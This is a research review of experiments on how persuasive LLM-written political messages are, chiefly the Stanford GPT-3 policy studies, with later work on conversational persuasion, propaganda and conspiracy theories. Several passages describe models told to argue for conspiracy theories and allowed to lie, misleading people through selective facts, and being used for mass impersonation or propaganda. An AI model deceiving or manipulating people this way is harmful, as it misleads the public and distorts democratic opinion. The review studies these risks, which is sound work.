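# How researchers read the finding that GPT-3 policy messages persuade as well as human ones

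## What the experiments measured and found

In November and December 2022, Stanford University researchers tested whether a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes replies to prompts, can change people's opinions on public policy. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that short messages by OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised readers' support for a policy by about two to four points on a scale from 0 to 100, about as much as messages by ordinary members of the public. Researchers disagree about what this means for politics. The lead author, Hui Bai, called the findings "concerning" in Stanford HAI's *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023) and asked for immediate consideration of regulation. Simon and Altay (2025), who discuss generative AI in elections generally rather than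 this study, argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that mass persuasion is hard with any tool and that AI has influenced elections less than many people feared.

### The design

All three studies were survey experiments, in which paid respondents read material that researchers assign at random and then answer questions about their views. Each participant read a brief explanation of a policy, said how strongly they supported it, read one message, and then answered the same questions about support again. Some participants read an argument for the policy, while the control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing or the licensing of events in a midsize town. Participants could not reply to the messages.

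A control group is necessary because people's answers can change between one asking and the next, regardless of what they read. Everyone answered twice and was randomly assigned what to read, so a gap between the groups at the second asking points to the message as the cause. Demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the researchers want, could still explain the gap. Participants gave their second answers in the same survey in which they read the message, and Bai and colleagues did not question them again later to see whether the change had lasted. They also did not record votes, donations or any other behavior.

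The researchers measured support for a policy by averaging a participant's answers to five questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the strongest support. One question in the smoking study was "Do you support or oppose a total smoking ban in all public spaces?" The researchers chose a fine scale because they expected small effects. On a seven-point scale, each step covers about 17 points out of 100, so a participant whose support rose by three points would probably give the same answer both times.

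The researchers estimated the effect with a regression, which in simplified form is:

support after = a + b × (read a persuasive message) + c × support before + error

The term in parentheses is 1 for someone who read a persuasive message and 0 for someone in the control group. The coefficient b is the attitude shift, the average difference in support between the two groups among people who started from the same level. Including the earlier answer makes the estimate of b more precise by removing much of the noise from differences in people's starting support. In the studies with several kinds of persuasive message, each kind has its own b. As a check, the researchers also analyzed the change from the first answer to the second and got very similar results.

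An average attitude shift of three points could come from every reader moving three points or from one reader in ten moving thirty, so it does not show what share of readers went from opposing the policy to supporting it. The average can also obscure differences between groups. In the first two studies, the LLM messages moved Democrats and people who already favored the policy more than they moved others.

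### Three studies and six policies

Study 1 was about a total ban on smoking in public places. Its 1,203 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and its LLM messages came from GPT-3. Study 2 was about a ban on assault weapons, a much more polarized issue in the United States, and used GPT-3.5. The researchers recruited its 2,016 participants to balance the parties, and ended with 780 Democrats and 760 Republicans. In Study 3, the researchers randomly assigned each of 1,610 people to answer questions about one of four policies: a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave or automatic voter registration. The LLM messages again came from GPT-3.5. The sample matched the US population in gender, race and age, but not in party, with 809 Democrats and 333 Republicans.

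Study 3 compared LLM messages with a control group and included no human-written arguments. The comparison between LLM and human messages therefore covers only two policies, smoking and assault weapons. Stanford HAI overstated the finding in 2023 when it reported that the AI messages were at least as persuasive as human ones "across all topics".

In Studies 1 and 2, the researchers excluded people whose support for the policy was already above 95, because they had almost no room to move upward. They also excluded people who failed an attention check, dropped out or left questions blank. This left 1,203 of the 2,096 people who responded to the advertisement for Study 1, and 2,016 of the 3,541 who responded for Study 2. Most of these criteria applied before random assignment, so they should not distort the comparison between groups. However, they mean that the result describes people with room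 to move, not the whole public. Study 3 kept the strongest supporters in, which probably lowered its average shift somewhat.

In Study 1, the researchers gave the LLM a prompt that began "Please try your best to write a message of about 200 words". They asked for a message that could persuade a reader to agree that "We should enforce a total smoking ban in public places." In Study 2, they used the same wording for an assault weapons ban but asked for about 250 words. They collected 50 LLM messages for each study and showed each reader one at random. Using 50 messages makes it much less likely that an effect comes from a quirk of one text. Study 3 had 15 messages for each of its four policies.

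The human condition also had 50 messages per study. Members of the public, who needed no experience in political persuasion, wrote them from the same prompt and were offered a cash bonus for the most persuasive one.

All the persuasive messages argued in favor of a policy, so the experiments did not test whether GPT-3 could lower support for a smoking ban as easily as raise it. For ethical reasons, the researchers also chose not to test whether false claims by an LLM persuade people. They infer from their results that someone could very likely use the models to persuade people with false claims.

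Studies 1 and 2 also had a "human-in-the-loop" condition. In each study, 300 people each read five LLM messages, drawn at random from the 50, and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade. Participants in this condition then read one of the chosen messages. This is closer to how a campaign would probably use an LLM, generating several drafts and having a person choose among them.

### Shifts in support

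The table lists each attitude shift in points relative to the control group, with its 95% confidence interval (the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at that level).

| Study | LLM messages | Human-written messages | LLM messages selected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: smoking ban (GPT-3) | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) |
| 2: assault weapons ban (GPT-3.5) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) |
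| 3: four policies (GPT-3.5) | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) | not tested | not tested |

None of the intervals includes zero, so the messages changed people's answers. In the two studies that tested both LLM and human messages, their effects differed by about half a point or less, and the difference was not statistically significant in either study.

The shift on assault weapons was half the size of the shift on smoking, which fits the idea that people hold firmer views on polarized issues. But the evidence for this is weak, because the two intervals overlap and the studies differed in model and sample as well as in policy. The shift in Study 3, which included polarized policies, was also nearly as large as the shift on smoking.

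The messages that people had selected produced the largest shift, 5.04 points on smoking, but it is less clear that the selection was the reason. When Bai and colleagues pooled the two studies, selected messages did better than unselected ones by 0.94 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88. That range includes both no gain and a gain of almost two points, which would double the effect found on assault weapons. Selected messages did not clearly beat the lay writers' messages either. They were 1.68 points ahead on smoking (−0.26 to 3.62) and level on assault weapons.

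The figure for Study 3 is an average over four policies, so it does not establish an effect for each one. In its 2023 announcement, Stanford HAI listed five policies on which readers of AI messages became "significantly more supportive": the smoking ban, gun control, the carbon tax, the child tax credit and parental leave. The sixth, automatic voter registration, is missing from the list, but this does not show that the messages failed there. Each policy in Study 3 had only about 400 participants, a quarter of the sample, so the confidence interval for one policy would be about twice as wide as the pooled one, or roughly 1.7 points in either direction. A real shift of one or two points on a single policy could easily miss statistical significance. The claim that LLM messages work across many issues is therefore best supported for the two policies with studies of their own and for the other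 four taken together.

In Studies 1 and 2 combined, readers of LLM messages also rated the policy 2.91 points smarter, 4.70 points more compassionate and 3.11 points more ethical than the control group did. The human-written messages had almost identical effects.

### The texts and their authors

The LLM and human messages had similar effects but differed in style. The researchers compared the 100 LLM messages from Studies 1 and 2 with the 100 human ones, using software that counts words in set categories. The LLM messages were longer (237 words on average, against 200), had more long words, and scored higher on an index of analytic language (83 against 59). The lay writers used "I" and similar words about once in every 150 words, while GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 almost never did and used "we" instead. Humans also used "they" and negations such as "not" about twice as often. The two sets did not differ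 significantly in emotional tone or sentence length.

The LLM messages were nearly a fifth longer than the human ones, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of how the models wrote.

Readers noticed some of the differences in style. On a 100-point scale, they rated LLM authors three to four points higher than human authors for being well informed and logical, about seven points lower for anger, and about nine points lower for storytelling. They also rated LLM authors as slightly less unique, but this difference was only marginally significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Ratings of warmth, creativity, morality and authenticity did not differ significantly, even though the word-counting software scored the human texts far higher on authenticity.

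Few readers suspected that AI had written the message they read. In Study 2, the researchers asked participants who had most likely written it. Among those who had read an unselected LLM message, 94.4% chose something other than "An artificial intelligence program", about the same as the 94.7% among readers of human-written messages. The researchers registered their plan for Study 2 five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, when most people had little experience of AI-written text. Readers who now see such text every day might guess differently.

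Bai and colleagues also asked whether readers' impressions of a message's author could explain its persuasiveness. They used mediation analysis, which splits a message's effect into the part that works through a measured impression and the part that doesn't. LLM messages had an estimated advantage over human ones of 0.40 points through the impression that the author used facts and evidence, 0.38 through logical reasoning and 0.28 through a less angry voice. Human messages had an estimated advantage of 0.60 points through the impression that the author was unique and 0.72 through originality.

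The researchers advise caution about these numbers, with good reason. They randomized which message each participant read, but not what the participant thought of its author. Participants may have rated an author as logical because the message had already persuaded them. To settle the matter, researchers would have to vary how logical a text is while keeping the rest of it the same. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) goes beyond the data in reporting that participants themselves attributed the power of human appeals to narrative and personal experience. Participants rated the message authors, and the researchers used a statistical model to link those ratings to persuasion.

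In November 2023 the team gave the smoking-ban prompt to GPT-4, a newer OpenAI model, and found its messages linguistically similar to those of GPT-3. They concluded that the effects would likely persist with newer models. That is plausible for this prompt, but they did not test the GPT-4 messages on readers.

### From preprint to journal article

The work circulated for more than two years as a preprint, a manuscript shared before peer review, and its wording became more careful before publication. An early abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion*, mentions only GPT-3, although GPT-3.5 wrote the messages in two of the three studies. It describes the model as capable of influencing "the beliefs of humans". Another version of the abstract, in Bai, Voelkel and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade humans on political issues* (2023), names both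 models and refers to "political attitudes" instead. Both abstracts report 4,836 participants, while the journal article reports 4,829, a difference too small to matter for any of the estimates.

The title also changed, from "Artificial intelligence" to "LLM-generated messages" and from "political issues" to "policy issues". "Policy issues" is closer to what the team tested, since no participant answered questions about a candidate or a party. In the preprint the LLM messages were "as persuasive as" those of lay humans, and in the article they are "similarly effective in influencing policy attitudes". The 2023 abstract that names both models ends by calling for immediate attention to regulating misuse. In the journal version that call appears in the discussion instead, where the authors still want policymakers to treat the matter as urgent but add that they cannot yet confidently recommend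 a particular policy, partly because it is unclear how people will use the technology.

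## Which humans the model matched

The lay writers whose messages GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 matched came from Prolific, a website that also supplied most of the readers. Bai and colleagues accepted only writers who already supported the policy at 60 or more out of 100, so no one had to argue against their own views. The writers worked from the same prompt as the LLM, had to write at least 125 words on smoking or 200 on assault weapons, and knew that a future participant would read their message. The most persuasive message earned a $100 bonus, which averaged about $2 per writer with 50 writers per policy.

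Bai and colleagues call the persuasive capacity of everyday people "a critical benchmark" of human-like performance. One misuse they worry about is someone using an LLM to impersonate many ordinary citizens in online comments or letters to elected officials. The benchmark is right for that misuse because the text only has to be as good as what real citizens write.

But campaigns and professional propagandists do not usually hire writers from a survey website. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) criticize the Stanford study because crowdsourced messages can be poor. A party that already employs communication experts learns little from a finding that an LLM matches members of the public. Bai and colleagues accept that experts might write more persuasive appeals than LLMs, and suggest that campaigns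 with fewer resources might therefore use LLM messages the most.

### How close the match was

To compare LLM and human messages directly, Bai and colleagues ran a second regression without the control group. The LLM effect minus the human effect was 0.26 points on smoking (95% confidence interval −1.60 to 2.12) and −0.52 points on assault weapons (−1.74 to 0.70). Neither difference was statistically significant, but this does not show that the two effects are equal.

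On assault weapons, the human messages raised support by 2.35 points. If the true difference lies at the lower limit of the interval, the LLM messages raised it by 2.35 − 1.74 = 0.61 points, about a quarter of the human effect. At the upper limit, they raised it by 2.35 + 0.70 = 3.05 points, or 1.3 times the human effect. The same calculation for smoking gives a range from about half to 1.6 times the human effect. Neither range includes the uncertainty in the human effect itself, so the real uncertainty is wider.

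Combining the two studies, with more weight on the more precise one, narrows the estimated difference to about −0.3 points, with an interval from roughly −1.3 to 0.7. That interval is still consistent with LLM messages being half as effective as human ones. The samples were large enough to detect a message's effect, but small for comparing two kinds of message. Study 2 had a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 1.87 points, about the size of the whole LLM effect in that study.

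The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 24.57 times more likely on smoking, and 22.74 times more likely on assault weapons, if LLM and human messages did not differ in effect than if they did. This is positive evidence for similarity, which a non-significant result alone cannot provide. But a Bayes factor depends on how large a difference the rival hypothesis predicts. If that hypothesis treats gaps of ten points as plausible, a result near zero is strong evidence against it, even when the data are too imprecise to distinguish a gap of zero from a gap of one. In the smoking study, for example, the LLM messages that people had selected beat the human-written ones by 1.68 points, half the size of the human-written messages' own effect, and the Bayes factor still favored "no difference" by 6.44 to 1.

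A large gap in persuasiveness is therefore unlikely on the two policies where the researchers compared LLM and human messages, but a gap of about one point remains plausible. That would be a third to a half of a message's effect, since messages move readers by only two or three points. The journal article's "similarly effective" fits these results better than the preprint's stronger wording.

### Would expert writers have won?

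Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues compared GPT-4 with eight consultants from US political consulting firms. They asked the consultants to write messages of under 200 words and gave GPT-4 nearly the same instruction. The messages argued for and against three positions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. The 4,955 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, then rated how much they agreed with the positions.

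GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.01 points when arguing for the positions and by 2.35 points when arguing against them. Almost all of the lead came from right-leaning messages. GPT-4 was 4.14 points ahead when arguing that elections are rigged, 3.39 points ahead when arguing for deportations and 6.27 points ahead when arguing against vaccine mandates. On the left-leaning side of each issue, the gap was at most 1.5 points and never statistically significant.

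All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. The consultants' right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so they do not seem to have put less effort into them, but they may have been worse at defending views they reject. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by using only writers who supported the policy. When the consultants argued for their own side, as Bai's writers did, the result was again roughly a tie.

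That tie rests on nine texts by consultants, three for each left-leaning position. Hackenburg and colleagues note that professionals may be more used to writing slogans and speeches than messages of 8 to 12 sentences, and may work in teams for weeks. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could match a few consultants on a short writing task, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could match a campaign that tests and revises its material.

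Other evidence suggests that expertise may not help much with such messages. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked 1,524 political practitioners to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. The practitioners did barely better than chance, and no better than laypeople. In AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, co-author Joshua Kalla concludes that practitioners have "fairly poor intuitions" about what people will find persuasive. Someone might still write persuasive messages without being able to predict their effects. But a consultant who cannot tell which of two drafts will work better has trouble improving either, so the finding weakens the assumption that professionals would easily have beaten GPT-3.

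Other comparisons of LLMs and humans found a similar average, but results varied widely between studies. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, to compare studies that used different scales. The average advantage of LLMs was 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093.

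These numbers are small, but the effects of political messages are also small in the same units. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval runs from about −1.4 to 2.8 points, which is as large as the attitude shifts that Bai and colleagues found. The meta-analysis also doesn't independently support their result, since they supplied two of its 12 estimates.

The results also vary a lot around the average. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The studies ranged from single vaccination messages to conversations about quiz answers, and some measured only how effective readers thought a message was. When the researchers analyzed model, topic and format together, LLMs did worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations. They warn that 12 estimates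 are too few for an analysis with so many factors. The same analysis ranked GPT-3 models above GPT-4 models, which is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

### Expert persuaders in conversation

Studies of conversation have tested much more skilled human persuaders than studies of written messages have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with either a human or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were much newer than GPT-3.5 and included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

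The human persuaders included ordinary Prolific workers, much like the lay writers in the Stanford study. The researchers also ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

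| Human persuaders | Attitude shift in points (95% interval) | AI's lead over them in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

AI won every comparison, but the debaters moved people almost twice as far as the ordinary workers did. That difference matters for the Stanford result too because, at least in conversation, an AI that only matches ordinary people is much less persuasive than the best human persuaders.

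Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, and their improvement was not statistically significant.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies worked better. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. In the first two experiments, groups that made more claims persuaded more, whether or not the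 claims were accurate. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage probably came from delivering more information faster. But the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The experiment measured behavior, which Bai and colleagues did not, but giving away part of a £1 bonus costs people very little. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus and detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

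These results don't show who would write the better static message. In a conversation, the AI could answer each objection immediately and write well over a thousand words in total. When a lay writer and an LLM each produce one text of about 200 words, the AI loses most of its length advantage, and its speed no longer matters because the reader doesn't wait while either of them writes. The closest match in the 2026 study is the slowed-down AI, which only tied with the coached debaters, but it could still respond to what people said. Skilled humans might also do better with time to revise a text than when typing replies to a stranger.

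### Newer models

The similar wording of GPT-3's and GPT-4's messages is weak evidence that they persuade equally well. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, LLM and human texts differed in style but not clearly in persuasiveness.

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 newer models write 720 static messages of about 200 words on ten US issues and measured their effects on 25,982 people. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to leading systems of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They cite the Stanford study as evidence that LLMs can argue as persuasively as laypeople.

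Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly. Persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in model size. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than a model with only seven billion parameters.

Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. Once they accounted for these scores, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The leading models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected little further gain from making models larger.

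None of the 24 models significantly beat the human benchmark, ten messages that researchers had written and already found persuasive. These messages were a tougher standard than unselected texts by lay writers, although only about 1,300 participants read them. The results support Bai and colleagues' expectation that the effects would persist, and suggest that in 2024 better models did not write much more persuasive short messages. However, the researchers did not train the models specifically to persuade, and they note that doing so could make them more persuasive.

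Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people, though in conversations. They list the Stanford study among those that used earlier models, and argue that the important comparison is with real campaign material. In their first experiment, chatbots added 20.3 percentage points to the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. A 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate making the case added 13.5 points. These figures measure changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with attitude shifts on a 0–100 scale.

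In the second experiment, the models' estimated effects ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models to rely on information did not make them more persuasive overall, and it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. This makes it less certain that the amount of information explains why AI persuades so well in conversation.

Chen and colleagues compared a text conversation with an AI to a short campaign video, so the two differed both in whether the persuader was an AI or a human and in whether people took part in a conversation or only watched. The AI's lead over the videos therefore doesn't show that newer models write better static messages either.

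## Why small shifts are read as a warning

The attitude shifts of two to four points that Bai and colleagues found are averages, and the same average shift can add many supporters to a policy or none. Suppose anyone above 50 on the 0–100 scale counts as a supporter, and every opponent starts at 30. If every opponent moves up three points, none becomes a supporter. If one in ten moves up 30 points and the rest stay put, the average shift is still three points, but a tenth of the opponents become supporters.

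Averages in real data can hide such differences too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An LLM then argued for or against that theory in conversation. In the first experiment, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the LLM argued for the theory and fell by an average of 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these shifts was not statistically significant. But 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the LLM argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

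A three-point shift in policy support also doesn't mean a three-point change in votes. Someone who becomes more supportive of a carbon tax may still vote for a candidate who opposes it, because other issues or party loyalty matter more to them. The shift occurs only among people who read the message. If one voter in ten reads it, a three-point shift among readers is a 0.3-point shift across the electorate.

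Public accounts often leave out the steps between a small shift in opinion and a significant effect. In 2023, Stanford HAI called the effects relatively small but added that such shifts, "extrapolated across a polarizing topic and a voting-population scale", could prove significant. That would require nearly every voter to read the messages and their policy views to affect how they vote, and Bai and colleagues tested neither condition.

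Accounts of newer research also blur the difference between a shift in preference and a changed vote. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people chat with an LLM that argued for a leading candidate in a national election. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 participants talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at two to three points on a 0–100 scale. They contrast this with an estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and suggest that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". But points on a preference scale and percentage points of the vote are different units. A Trump supporter whose preference for Harris rises from 10 to 14 has moved four points and will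 probably still vote for Trump. The comparison in Lin and colleagues' abstract is fairer, because it compares effects on candidate preference with those of video advertisements. A headline such as Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* can easily lead readers to think that votes changed.

### The argument from scale

Small effects could still be a reason for concern if messages cost almost nothing to produce. Someone who wants ten thousand different letters in favor of a policy would normally have to recruit or pay many writers. An LLM can produce the letters quickly for very little money, so even if it is only about as persuasive as an ordinary person, one actor can use it to have as much influence as a large group of writers.

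Bai and colleagues make this argument themselves when they warn that messages from impersonated citizens could flood social media, text messages and newspapers' letters pages. They also see harmless and useful applications, such as drafting speeches a campaign would have written anyway or helping citizens who struggle to put their views into words.

One of the researchers' examples hardly depends on the attitude shift. Thousands of letters from invented constituents can distort a legislator's picture of public opinion without changing anyone's view of the policy, as long as the letters pass as human writing. The more relevant evidence for this danger is that few readers in Study 2 suspected an AI author.

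Robb Willer, who led the research team, worries more about how people might use the technology than about the size of the effects. In November 2025 he told Walsh that a shift of a few percent would not by itself "destabilize society". But he thought foreign or domestic actors might flood social media with AI-generated campaigns during the 2026 US midterm elections to deepen political divisions.

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna takes the Stanford study's small effects as evidence against the idea that AI is "hyper-persuasive". McKenna doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than humans, because people are naturally wary of those who try to influence them. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues instead that AI will far exceed human persuasive ability within our lifetimes.

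McKenna's own concern would remain even if AI gave people only honest arguments. Nobody can think of every argument on an issue, so people rely on others to supply them, and they think better when those arguments fairly represent the different sides. Writing arguments takes humans time and effort, which limits how much any one group can contribute. McKenna fears that a few powerful actors with the money and technology to run persuasive AI could escape that limit and dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments".

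The weak point of this argument is that AI makes messages cheap for everyone to produce. If a small campaign can produce as much text as a large one, AI might make the supply of arguments more balanced. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, provide some support for this. They had 76,977 people in the UK talk with LLMs about political issues, and trained a separate model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available LLM from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so companies with the best training methods may keep an advantage. Control over what people see, through social media feeds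 or popular chatbots, is also much harder to copy than the ability to write.

### Do the messages polarize?

Willer's worry about polarization rests partly on who changed their minds. In Studies 1 and 2 combined, the estimated effect of LLM messages was 5.16 points smaller for the strongest Republicans than for the strongest Democrats (95% confidence interval 2.16 to 8.16). This gap is larger than the average effect in either study, so the messages may have barely moved strong Republicans. According to the estimates, LLM messages also moved someone whose initial support was 80 about three points more than someone whose initial support was 20.

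However, every message argued for either a smoking ban or an assault weapons ban, and both policies restrict something for public safety. The party gap could come from the side the messages took, and the human-written messages produced a similar gap of 3.93 points (0.90 to 6.95). To separate the effect of AI from the effect of the argument, researchers would also need to test messages that oppose the same policies.

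The pattern for prior support looks more specific to AI, because Bai and colleagues found no sign of it for human-written messages. But they also found no clear sign of it for the LLM messages that people had selected from the same set of 50 texts. If AI writing itself hardened supporters' views, the selected texts should probably have done so too. These analyses were exploratory, and a smaller effect on opponents is not a backlash, because supporters and opponents can move in the same direction while the gap between them grows.

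Conversation studies found the opposite pattern. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the average shift was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. Lin and colleagues' chatbots were also more persuasive with people who opposed the candidate the chatbot supported. Smithsonian magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot, while Harris supporters moved more than two points toward Trump after talking with the pro-Trump one. These results suggest that AI could narrow political divisions if people talked to chatbots that disagreed with them. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, and people who can choose might prefer one that shares their views.

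### Propaganda and conspiracy theories

Another reading of the Stanford result concerns disinformation. Bai and colleagues did not test false claims, but Goldstein, Chao and colleagues had already tested GPT-3 propaganda in December 2021, for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They started with six articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 the original article's main point in a sentence or two, and three propaganda articles on other topics as models of style. They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each main point, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall.

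Without reading an article on the topic, 24.4% of respondents agreed. After reading a GPT-3 article, 43.5% did, and after reading the original propaganda, 47.4% did. When the researchers removed the two GPT-3 articles, out of 18, that missed the main point, the figure for GPT-3 rose to 45.6%, which was not significantly different from the figure for the original propaganda. When they improved the prompts and used only the best article on each topic, the GPT-3 figure rose to 52.7%.

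Much of the apparently large gap between the increase of 19 percentage points and the attitude shifts in the Stanford study may come from the measure. Respondents answered on a five-point scale, which the researchers scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. If 19.1% of respondents had moved one step, from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", the average would have risen by only 0.191 × 25 = 4.8 points. Most respondents had probably also never thought about who would fund the border wall, whereas many Americans already have firm views on guns.

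In a policy brief, Goldstein and colleagues warned that LLMs enable persuasive propaganda at much lower cost and with little effort. *Generative propaganda* examines one such case, a Russian-backed website that published more articles on a wider range of topics after it adopted AI tools. Dolan (2025) reports that the researchers found no loss of credibility or persuasiveness.

The clearest evidence that LLMs can persuade people of false claims comes from Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, which used conversations rather than static messages. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when the researchers asked it to argue for a theory and allowed it to lie. When they told it to use only accurate information, the increase fell to 4.6 points, partly because GPT-4o ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it could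 still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. In a later experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

Some of the experiments' results are also encouraging. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the LLM had misled them and had another chatbot correct the false claims. Belief then fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and addressed each person's conversation in detail, which rarely happens outside an experiment. Participants were also more cautious about what they would post. After an LLM argued against a theory, the share who said they would post in favor of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations meant to promote a theory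 raised that share by less than nine points with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and none of the increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories instead, the share fell by 20.8 points.

### Supply, demand and attention

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) dispute the inference that cheaper production will give misinformation widespread influence. They discuss AI and misinformation in general, not the Stanford experiments. They argue that false content is already abundant, free and easy to find, yet the average internet user sees very little of it. A small group, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumes most of it because they look for it. More supply will change little unless there is unmet demand, and AI doesn't give people more time to read. They add that reaching an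 audience costs more than writing the text, and AI mostly lowers the cost of writing.

They also argue that people consume so much more reliable content than misinformation that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation. For example, suppose people read 50 reliable articles for every misleading one. If AI makes reliable articles 1% more appealing, people read half an article more. Misleading articles would have to become 50% more appealing to gain the same half article.

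This is a strong reply to the fear that AI-written falsehoods will displace reliable news, but a weaker one to other versions of the warning. The estimate compares reliable with misleading content, so it does not cover one-sided messages without falsehoods, which are McKenna's main concern. It also has little bearing on fake letters to legislators, whose offices receive mail whether they want it or not. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

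They also set aside the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then misinform them, which they considered entirely speculative in 2023. Costello and colleagues note that many people now use chatbots to look for information. A company that instructed its chatbot to favor a political view would not have to compete for those users' attention, because they would already be asking it questions.

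### Persuasion and loss of control

Long-term relationships with AI are a central concern for some researchers who study catastrophic risks. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes argues that if AI made it much easier to pass on an ideology and keep people loyal to it, the most aggressively expanding ideologies would gain an advantage. People might then let themselves and their children hear only from AI systems that shared their beliefs, for fear of manipulation by others. In the worst case, this could lead to permanent authoritarian rule or to isolated groups that cannot cooperate on dangerous technologies.

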